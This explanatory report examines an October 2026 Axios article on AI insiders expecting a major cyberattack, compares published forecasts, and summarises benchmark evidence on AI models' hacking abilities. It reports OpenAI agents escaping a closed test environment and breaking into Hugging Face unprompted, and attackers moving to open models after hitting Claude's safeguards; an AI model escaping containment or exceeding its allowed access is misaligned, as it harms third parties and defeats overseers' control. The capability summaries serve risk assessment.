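# The October 2026 Axios report that AI insiders expect a major cyberattack within six to 12 months

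## What did Axios report, and was it a survey?

On 9 October 2026 the American news site Axios published Maria Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), an article about how leading artificial intelligence companies were preparing for a disaster involving their technology. Curi reported that company executives thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack large enough to cut people off from their banks, the internet or even electricity and water. She also reported that many people in the industry expected "a major event" within six to 12 months.

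The Axios article ("the October report") is ordinary journalism based on conversations with unnamed people, and it is vague about what they expect and when. Curi does not describe a survey. Other outlets retold the article in English, Russian, Ukrainian and Czech, and some described it as a survey in which experts predicted a major incident within a year.

### The wording

The forecast consists of three statements, each about a different group of people. The two companies Curi names are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude.

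| Whose view | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | "a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack" | No date |
| "many top AI researchers and executives" | "a major incident", which they believe is inevitable | No date |
| "Many AI industry insiders" | "a major event" | "in the next six to 12 months" |

Only the executives' statement mentions a cyberattack, and only the insiders' statement has a time limit. Most readers will combine the two, and Curi may well have meant them to, since the whole article is about one kind of catastrophe. But the insiders' statement would apply equally to an insider who expected something else, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control and does expensive but local damage.

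The claim about inevitability has less support than it seems to. Curi linked the words "is inevitable" to an earlier Axios story, Sam Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026), about a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the internet in the next six to 12 months. Nobody Sabin quotes calls a major incident inevitable, and several security specialists doubt Amodei's scenario. Amodei had publicly given the same "six to 12 months" timeframe about four weeks before the October report, and some of the insiders may simply have been repeating it. Curi gives no way to tell whether they were, but if they were, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent guesses.

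The Axios story is about politics. The executives were planning for public anger after a disaster. They assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the November midterm elections and would move fast to shut AI down, so they were hurrying to educate members of Congress and influence any laws that followed. The sentence about six to 12 months opens the article's closing passage on what to watch, and the points below it are about party divisions and proposed bans.

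An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and added, "These scenarios are not treated as inevitable." Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's reply does not contradict the claim that many researchers and executives privately think an incident is inevitable, because the spokesperson was describing the company's exercises, not its staff's beliefs. Still, the only company to speak on the record distanced itself from "inevitable", the strongest word in the article. OpenAI gave no view on the six-to-12-month period.

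### Two routes to a disaster

Curi describes two ways the event could happen. A swarm of AI agents could break out of a company's internal test environment, or a person could find unexpected ways to misuse models that are already available.

A model here is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction. In February, Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2026) described agents more briefly as "chatbots that can take their own actions inside digital systems". A swarm is many agents working together on one task.

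Developers try out new agents in a test environment, a set of computers sealed off so that nothing the agents do can reach anyone else, but the seal can fail. *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, described hundreds of OpenAI agents getting out of a theoretically closed environment and onto the internet. The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the agents that broke into it in July 2026 initially had no internet access. They had a test to solve, concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution, and found a way online. This route differs from ordinary crime because no person had told the agents to attack anybody.

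Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. Curi's example is a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Some of those tools drew on open-weight models, which are a large part of why the companies expect trouble. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's files, so its maker cannot withdraw it. Requests to a commercial model such as Claude pass through the company's own computers, where staff can watch for abuse and cut off an attacker. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin of malicious users who ran into Claude's safeguards and then moved to open models. Nobody can cut them off from those models, although they still have to pay for the computers to run them.

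A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Confusing the two makes news that an AI model has found thousands of flaws sound worse, because many flaws sit in parts of a program that an attacker cannot reach, or need conditions that rarely occur together. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter of 3 November 2026 made the same point about election systems: "Just because a security flaw exists doesn't mean hackers can exploit it".

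The services that the executives worry about are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure quickly harms the public, such as power, water, banking, transport and hospitals. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and operators in some sectors protect their systems much better than those in others.

### What the October report leaves out

A survey, in the usual sense, has a defined group of people, a method of choosing whom to ask, the same question for everyone, and a count of the answers. The October report has none of these. Curi does not say how many people spoke to Axios, what their names or employers were, how the reporters found them, or what the reporters asked. No one in the article gives a probability for the forecast either. A person who "believes" that something will happen may think it 55 per cent likely or 95 per cent likely, and that difference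 matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on backup generators.

Axios also gives no total for "many", which could loosely mean eight people out of ten or eight out of 80. If other insiders told Axios that they expected no such attack, the report doesn't include them. That is acceptable in a news story about confidential planning, where people talk on condition of anonymity, but it would be a mistake to treat the report as a measurement of opinion in the industry.

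The missing definition of "major" probably matters most. The executives describe an attack that takes down banks, the internet or the power supply. The South Korean case, which Curi offers as a sign of the damage one person can do, was a theft of data. The forecast is fairly easy to satisfy if a much bigger theft would count, but harder if it requires something like a blackout.

Axios had come closer to a survey in February. For Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter of 24 February (2026), to which Curi links on the words "catastrophic AI event", reporters asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like, and printed their names and answers. Seven people whom reporters picked cannot stand for a whole field. But readers can at least see how far apart they were:

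- Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics".
- Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, could imagine the lights going out in a major city, but thought an attacker would concentrate on a few targets or one industry.
- Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described a group that loses control of its own agents, which then hit some poorly protected sector such as water.
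- Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale was coming and would not say whether it was one year away or five.

Any of them might have agreed with the words "a major event". The insiders in the October report may have differed just as much, which the one sentence attributed to all of them would not show.

### How the story changed in retelling

AzerNEWS's *AI experts warn of potential major cyberattack in coming months*, an English-language version from Azerbaijan, refers to "experts surveyed by Axios" instead of insiders who told Axios something. AzerNEWS also wrote that "most researchers" consider a major incident increasingly likely, where Curi had "many". The change matters because "most" means more than half of a group, and nobody had counted one. But AzerNEWS softened the forecast, from an event that "will occur" to one that "could occur".

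The description of the report as a survey may come from translation. The Russian newspaper MK, in *В США руководство ИИ-корпораций готовится к бунту человечества* (2026), wrote of "инсайдеры, опрошенные Axios" (insiders), and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN wrote of "опитані фахівці" (specialists). Both participles can mean either "interviewed" or "polled". Inc. Russia also used "опрошенных" when retelling a November Axios column, for which Axios had talked to more than 50 leaders. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg wrote in *Светът е изправен пред киберкриза* that Axios had interviewed them, and the Greek site ot.gr wrote in *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (2026) that Axios had "asked" them. A writer working in English from a Russian or Ukrainian text could easily have chosen "surveyed".

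A small difference in wording also hints that AzerNEWS's quotation may have been translated out of English and back. The spokesperson said "a range of potential scenarios", but AzerNEWS quotes OpenAI as discussing "some potential scenarios", and UNIAN's quotation, in Ukrainian, also has "some". Neither outlet names an intermediate text, so translation remains a guess.

Translation cannot be the whole explanation, because careful versions exist in the same languages. RBC-Ukraine's *Готуються до бунту* kept the word "insiders" and mentioned no survey. Kommersant's *Axios: разработчики ИИ просчитывают последствия потенциальной ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) attributed the story to industry sources and kept both "many" and "inevitable", but omitted the six-to-12-month period. Some English-language writers also changed the story. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event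 fallout* turned the insiders into "many industry experts". Czech public television made the same substitution in ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, though it kept the detail that these people had told Axios. An expert presumably knows something about power grids or bank networks, whereas an insider only has to work in the industry and might write policy papers there.

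The most common change was to combine statements that Curi had kept separate. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* says that many insiders expect the catastrophe within six to 12 months, "most likely as a cyberattack". Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* also combined them, and added that insiders see such an attack as a question of when, not whether. It also replaced the lone hacker in the South Korean case with "rogue AI agents", which moves the example from one of Curi's routes to the other. In the Russian business daily Vedomosti, *Axios: ИИ-компании США просчитывают реакции на возможную киберкатастрофу* (2026) says that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally regard a major cyber incident as a serious risk to the industry. The October report mentions the two only as leaders the public might turn against.

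### When the period ends

"In the next six to 12 months" could mean that the attack will happen by some date between 9 April and 9 October 2027, or that it will happen between those two dates. An attack in January 2027 would fit the first reading but would be too early for the second.

Headline writers went both ways. Life.ru's *Осталось не более года* translates as "No more than a year is left", which is a deadline. The Russian technology site iXBT chose *«Восстание ИИ» может начаться через полгода* (2026), "An 'AI uprising' may begin in half a year", which puts the start of the danger six months off. (The text beneath is much calmer and speaks of "some" industry figures who think a serious incident possible.)

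"Within six to 12 months" more naturally means a deadline than a window that opens in six months, since people who fear an attack seldom have grounds to rule out the next few months. They might if they thought the necessary AI models were still half a year away, so the phrase could mean a window. It may also be that some insiders said six months and others said a year, and Curi combined their answers into one phrase.

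Under both readings, the forecast period ends on 9 October 2027, so a spring without a major attack would not prove the insiders wrong. The choice of reading matters only if an attack happens before 9 April 2027, and as of 6 December 2026 about four months of that period remain.

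## What dates and probabilities have others given?

Several research groups have surveyed large numbers of people about AI disasters and published the odds, and a few prominent figures have predicted dates. Almost none of these forecasts are about the event in the October report. Some questions group cyberattacks with bioweapons, others count accidents, and the periods end between December 2026 and 2050. Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, gave the estimate closest to the October report in both event and period. It put the chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year at one in three.

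### Surveys that produced numbers

The largest survey comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The researchers recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The questions covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the kinds they claimed to know about, so each figure is based on answers from between 34 and 163 people.

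For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be by September 2030. Harm counted as "catastrophic" if it involved more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples of intangible harm.

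Press accounts of the study give the risk from cyberattacks as either about 21 per cent or about 12 per cent, and both are correct because they refer to different scenarios. The experts' average estimate was a 21.0 per cent chance of catastrophe (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) if companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and 12 per cent if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

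Both figures are for the category "weapons & cyberattacks", which includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as malware, so neither is the probability of a huge cyberattack alone. Some experts may have been thinking mainly of an engineered pandemic. The category covers only deliberate use by people. Agents that break out on their own, one of the two routes in the October report, would fall under "dangerous capabilities", which has nearly the same figures (21.5 and 12 per cent). That category also includes misuse, so adding the two categories' figures would count some disasters twice.

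The definition also doesn't clearly require a single event. The experts were estimating harm over five years, so many medium-sized ransomware attacks might together exceed $100 billion, though a single blackout probably would not. The study's scale rates losses of up to $10 billion as only "severe". It has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the minimum for the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test. Many attacks that would fit the October report would therefore not count as catastrophes in the study.

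The news coverage left out some of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", although a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also qualify. Only three of the five risks Axios listed stayed above 10 per cent with mitigation, though the article implied that all five did. The risk from competition between AI developers, for example, fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent.

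Saeri and colleagues say that their experts specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers. They describe the results as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The scale may also have pushed the numbers up. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, which may explain why all 24 risks came out with at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigation.

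The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in a standing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent.

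Fifty deaths is a low threshold, which one plane crash could exceed, and 2050 is a long way off. Both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel also gave a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, and a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the 2031 chance by each group's probability for 2050 gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031 for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters, though nobody on the panel gave those figures directly.

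Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. This is close to what the October report describes, though the report is about attacks, not errors.

The LEAP experts put the probability of their event at about 16 per cent by 2031, lower than the MIT panel's 21 per cent by 2030 for one category of risk. This is odd, because the LEAP event requires only 50 deaths, from any AI-driven cause, while the MIT definition requires a million. The MIT definition is looser in some ways, because it includes intangible harm and perhaps accumulated losses, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. The LEAP figures deserve more trust because the question is narrower and because the superforecasters, who have no particular stake in AI, gave a higher probability than the experts. Experts usually give extreme outcomes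 higher odds than superforecasters do, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues.

LEAP's experts also forecast the yearly cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure.

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
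| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid case, the experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. Many of them expected the growth to come mostly from fraud using deepfakes and personalised messages. Losses could rise that fast without any bank or power station going offline, so high cybercrime losses alone would not confirm the October forecast.

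In the rapid case, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. It is unclear how likely the panel thinks this is. In an earlier wave, in 2025, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as a probability, then changed the wording after critics objected that it had never asked for one. AI has advanced a great deal since that wave.

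A much smaller survey was specifically about 2026. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the research organisation GovAI surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst worm so far, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. They asked respondents to compare a situation in which AI got no better with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build an "elite exploit" within three months of working alone. Such an exploit works against widely used software and spreads without anyone clicking on anything.

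The median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled from the first situation to the second. Halstead and Righetti treat all their numbers as order-of-magnitude guides, which is sensible with so few respondents. The forecast dates now look too late. The median expert thought AI would give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster thought 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had reached that level when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would reach it.

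None of the eight findings in the cybersecurity chapter of *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a date or a probability for a major attack. The report presents a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked for the US government or had done so. Among the 42 who answered the optional cybersecurity questions, 57 per cent expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers, although 81 per cent also expected it to improve every kind of cyber defence listed.

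The closest the survey came to a forecast of a major cyberattack was a question about AI operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. But a median of 33 per cent means that the typical respondent thought it probably would not. A reporter's summary of private conversations could easily overstate people's views in the same way.

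Tkeshelashvili also pointed out that the survey opened just after Mythos arrived and closed just before the Hugging Face break-in became known. The same people might give more worried answers now.

### Interviews and an open letter

Axios interviewed seven security experts in February for *The Big One*. Only Hayden, the former CIA director, spoke about timing, and his range was very wide ("maybe one year, five years?"). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, worried that attackers would cut the power and disable the backup systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, was most concerned about hospitals. The group tended to think a crisis that escalated by accident was at least as likely as a planned attack. Some said a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one, an idea that came up again in November.

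Sam Altman's warning dates from April 2026, but its most quoted words come from Axios, which had reported that senior officials feared new AI models "could enable a world-shaking cyberattack this year". Altman replied that this was "totally possible". Some retellings had Altman warning of an "upcoming" attack, which is a much stronger claim. "This year" ends on 31 December 2026, but other accounts give the period as the next 12 months, which would extend it to April 2027.

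In September Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", but he named no event or date. The same month, Amodei warned about agents taking over the internet and gave a date but no probability.

Similar deadlines were predicted before the current models existed. In January 2025, Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025) reported a forecast by Goldilock, a security company. Goldilock imagined an AI-powered version of Stuxnet that would find new targets for itself and break into them. The original worm may have destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. The two years end in early January 2027. The forecast was about the weapons attackers would have, so it could come true without anyone using one to cause a disaster.

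The most widely signed warning is an open letter of 27 August 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, including Visa, Mastercard and Citigroup. Techzine also lists Deutsche Telekom, General Motors and Uber. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories think organisations have only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) summarises the letter as warning that such attacks will become far more widespread within months. The sentence that both outlets quote refers only to "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses".

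The signatories of the warning predicted many attacks, so a few hundred extra break-ins at hospitals and water companies would fulfil their prediction, even if each was over in a day. They gave no probability, made no commitments and set themselves no deadlines. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo accepted their technical argument but told SiliconANGLE that the pace of repairs in critical infrastructure is "glacial". If Gallagher is right, a few months' notice will not help infrastructure operators much.

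### Bridgewater's one in three

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, published its estimate in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that the firm invests on the assumption that "an economically destabilizing attack" has a one-in-three chance of happening within a year. That year ends in November 2027, about a month after the period in the October report, and the predicted event is of a similar size. Of the numerical forecasts here, this one is the closest to the October report.

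A one-in-three chance is high for a disaster of this kind, but it means Bridgewater thinks the attack probably will not happen within the year. That is very different from the view of the insiders in the October report, who expected a major event. A reader who saw both stories could easily think Bridgewater's estimate confirmed the insiders' view. An investor can have good reason to prepare for an attack it does not expect, because even a one-in-ten chance would justify moving some money if the loss would be big enough.

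VandeHei and Allen quote the number without Bridgewater's reasoning or an explanation of what "economically destabilizing" means. The phrase also does not quite match the October report. An attack that corrupted trading records might cause panic in the markets without cutting off water or electricity, while a week without water in a mid-sized city would be a disaster for residents but might hardly register in national economic figures. One in three also looks like a round number that a firm picks for planning, not a measurement precise enough to distinguish 33 per cent from 25.

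### Forecasting sites

Each question on a forecasting site has resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. That would make these sites a good way to test the October report, but the available questions are about other events, and the probabilities below date from 2025, before this year's advances.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities and build up a track record, gave a 9 per cent chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. This was the site's closest question in subject to the Axios report, but the report is about attacks by AI or by people using it. The Metaculus question might not cover a hacker who used an AI model to shut down a conventional power grid.

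An older Metaculus question, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), did cover attacks that use AI, specifically large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It drew 132 forecasters, had a deadline of 1 January 2025, and resolved as no. The final probability was 0.4 per cent, but that is little evidence of the forecasters' skill, because by the end they could see that no such attack had happened.

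Two further questions show how much the size of the event matters:

- Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asked about a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It stood at 75 per cent in January 2025, with 135 forecasters.
- A version with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion stood at 40 per cent in October 2025.

Both forecasts are about AI going wrong, so an attack by a criminal whose AI tools worked as intended would not count. But if forecasters nearly halve their estimate for a larger event, a forecast of "a major event" with no stated size could mean almost any probability.

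The most useful dates came from a small play-money prediction market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. Traders bet on when an AI's decisions or output would directly cause $1 billion of damage, with each death counting as $10 million. In October 2025 they gave this a 25 per cent chance by the end of 2026 and 45 per cent by the end of 2027, which is only 12 weeks after the Axios report's forecast period ends. But $1 billion of damage is a far lower threshold than a blackout that closes banks, and any kind of AI accident would count.

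### Frequent disruption instead of one catastrophe

VandeHei and Allen's column of 22 November 2026 names more subjects and covers a longer period than the October report, and at first sight appears to support it strongly. They had talked to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, from people who want AI developed as fast as possible to people who want it shut down. All of the leaders agreed that cyberattacks on companies and critical infrastructure would be "constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive" over the next 18 months, until May 2028. They compared the attacks to weather that people would have to live with every day.

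This is a weaker claim than the one in the October report. Dozens of short outages would be enough to make it fully true, even if no attack cut off a country's banks or power. VandeHei and Allen make a similar distinction, writing that most senior people in AI and government expect small attacks at the very least and "fear much larger ones". A catastrophe is among the attacks these leaders fear, and the only odds the column gives for one are Bridgewater's.

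The unanimity is less impressive for the same reason. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that there will be more cyberattacks next year. It would be a mistake to add these 50 leaders to the insiders in the October report who expect a disaster by October 2027. Both stories also come from Axios, which may have spoken to some of the same people for each.

The October report and the November column overlap somewhat at the lower end. The best case that leaders described to VandeHei and Allen includes losing access to a bank, or to air travel, for a day, and the October report also lists being cut off from banks. If one day counts as "a major event", the insiders were predicting little more than the column's best case, and they will probably turn out to be right. Even then, someone would have to establish that an attack caused the outage, since a bank that breaks its own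 network during a rushed upgrade would also cut off its customers. VandeHei and Allen write that most of the outages in the weeks before their column seem to have come from organisations trying to secure their systems, and they expect more of these.

VandeHei and Allen report a unanimous view of the next 18 months, which is a forecast even though they say they write "neither to forecast nor frighten". Nobody could score it as written, because they do not say how many outages would make disruption "constant".

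### The forecasts side by side

The table runs roughly in order of when each period ends.

| Source | Event | Period | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, in Axios | "World-shaking cyberattack" | 2026 | None ("totally possible") | Interview |
| Halstead and Righetti | Worm attack that does at least $10 billion of damage | 2026 | About triple the baseline, if AI makes elite exploits widely available | Pilot survey, 17 to 21 people |
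| Open letter, in Axios | AI-enabled attacks that organisations must prepare for | "Months" from August 2026 | None | Statement by more than 100 companies |
| The October report | "A major event" | By 9 October 2027 | None | Conversations with unnamed insiders |
| Bridgewater, in VandeHei and Allen | Economically destabilising attack | By November 2027 | One in three | Investment firm's planning assumption |
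| *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* | AI directly causes $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths | By end of 2027 | 45% (October 2025) | Prediction market |
| Metaculus | US blackout from a cyberattack on AI systems | Before 2028 | 9% (October 2025) | Forecasting site |
| VandeHei and Allen | Constant, highly disruptive cyberattacks | To May 2028 | None (unanimous) | Talks with more than 50 leaders |
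| Saeri and colleagues | Over one million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | To September 2030 | 21% with no new measures, 12% with mitigation | Three-round survey of 272 experts |
| Hayden, in Axios | Attack on an unprecedented scale | "Maybe one year, five years?" | None ("assured") | Interview |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2031 | About 16% (experts), 18% (superforecasters), by multiplication | Panel survey |
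| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By end of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) | Panel survey |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 75% (January 2025) | Forecasting site |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | 33% (median) | Survey of 111 practitioners |

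## How much of a cyberattack can AI carry out now?

The best AI models can now take over a small, poorly defended company network on their own if someone gives them initial access inside it. They are also very good at finding flaws in widely used software. An attack on the scale described in the October report would require other abilities, such as staying hidden from a security team and operating unfamiliar industrial equipment, and there is much less evidence that AI models have these.

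An attack usually has four stages. The attacker finds a target with a weakness, gets in, moves from the first computer to more important ones, and then does the damage, such as stealing data, locking files or switching something off. Real attackers often get in with a stolen password or a deceptive email, but most tests of AI focus on software flaws.

### How testers measure hacking ability

Many of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its simplest test is the capture-the-flag contest, a format borrowed from human hacking competitions. The model gets a single problem and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof of solving it. AISI sorts the problems into four levels, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that normally require ten years' experience.

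According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in early 2024 solved about 10 per cent of cybersecurity problems at the second-lowest difficulty level, meant for people with one to three years' experience. In 2025 they solved about half. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved about 85 per cent at that level in April 2026. With a larger computing budget, the model also solved 73 per cent of the expert problems. No model had solved any expert problem before April 2025.

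A contest tests one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

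The third measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated it with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a time horizon of about three hours for two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Both models date from February 2026, so the same trend would give about ten hours by December. Growth may be faster, since AISI says the doubling has sped up and recent models exceeded its earlier trends. METR, another research organisation, finds a similar pace in ordinary software engineering, where the time horizon has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability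 is speeding past earlier projections*.

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a human expert, not how long the model works. Digital Today describes a problem that might take a human expert 12 hours and took OpenAI's GPT-5.5 just over ten minutes. A 50 per cent success rate gives the target little protection, because an attacker who fails can try again unless the failed attempt sets off an alarm.

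### Finding a weakness and getting in

Models are strongest at finding flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 already public vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is the most favourable of Anthropic's cyber tests. On the others, Mythos 5.2 finds flaws about as well as the cheaper Opus 5.5, according to a footnote cited in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

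Finding new flaws is better evidence of a model's skill than finding old ones, which its training data may describe. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that Firefox was one of the world's most hardened programs even before several earlier AI models had checked it for flaws.

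Turning a flaw into a working exploit is harder than finding one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the safety document it published with the model, includes a test in which the model attacks fully patched open-source software without hints. Mythos 5.1 found some kind of flaw in 78.7 per cent of trials, but gained control of the program on only 17 targets, out of roughly 830 starting points. Opus 5 found flaws just as often but gained control only four times.

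Models score much higher when the tester supplies the vulnerability. ExploitGym, a public test, contains 869 real vulnerabilities, and the model must write an exploit for each. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 48.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for its predecessor. Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 341, or 39 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card.

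These scores may partly reflect what the models memorised in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100 per cent on the standard version and 39 per cent on flaws from June to August 2026. The recent flaws could be harder, but 39 per cent is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against a flaw that nobody has written about. That score is still more than three times the 11.5 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

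The security firm Irregular ran the most realistic of these tests, using current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra met the objective in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only rough. Astra found a new flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

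### Moving through a network

AISI's company range starts after the break-in, with the model already on one computer. Models improved quickly on it in 2026. The table combines figures from The Decoder, AISI and *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models.

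| Model | Released | Average steps reached, of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Spring 2026 | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

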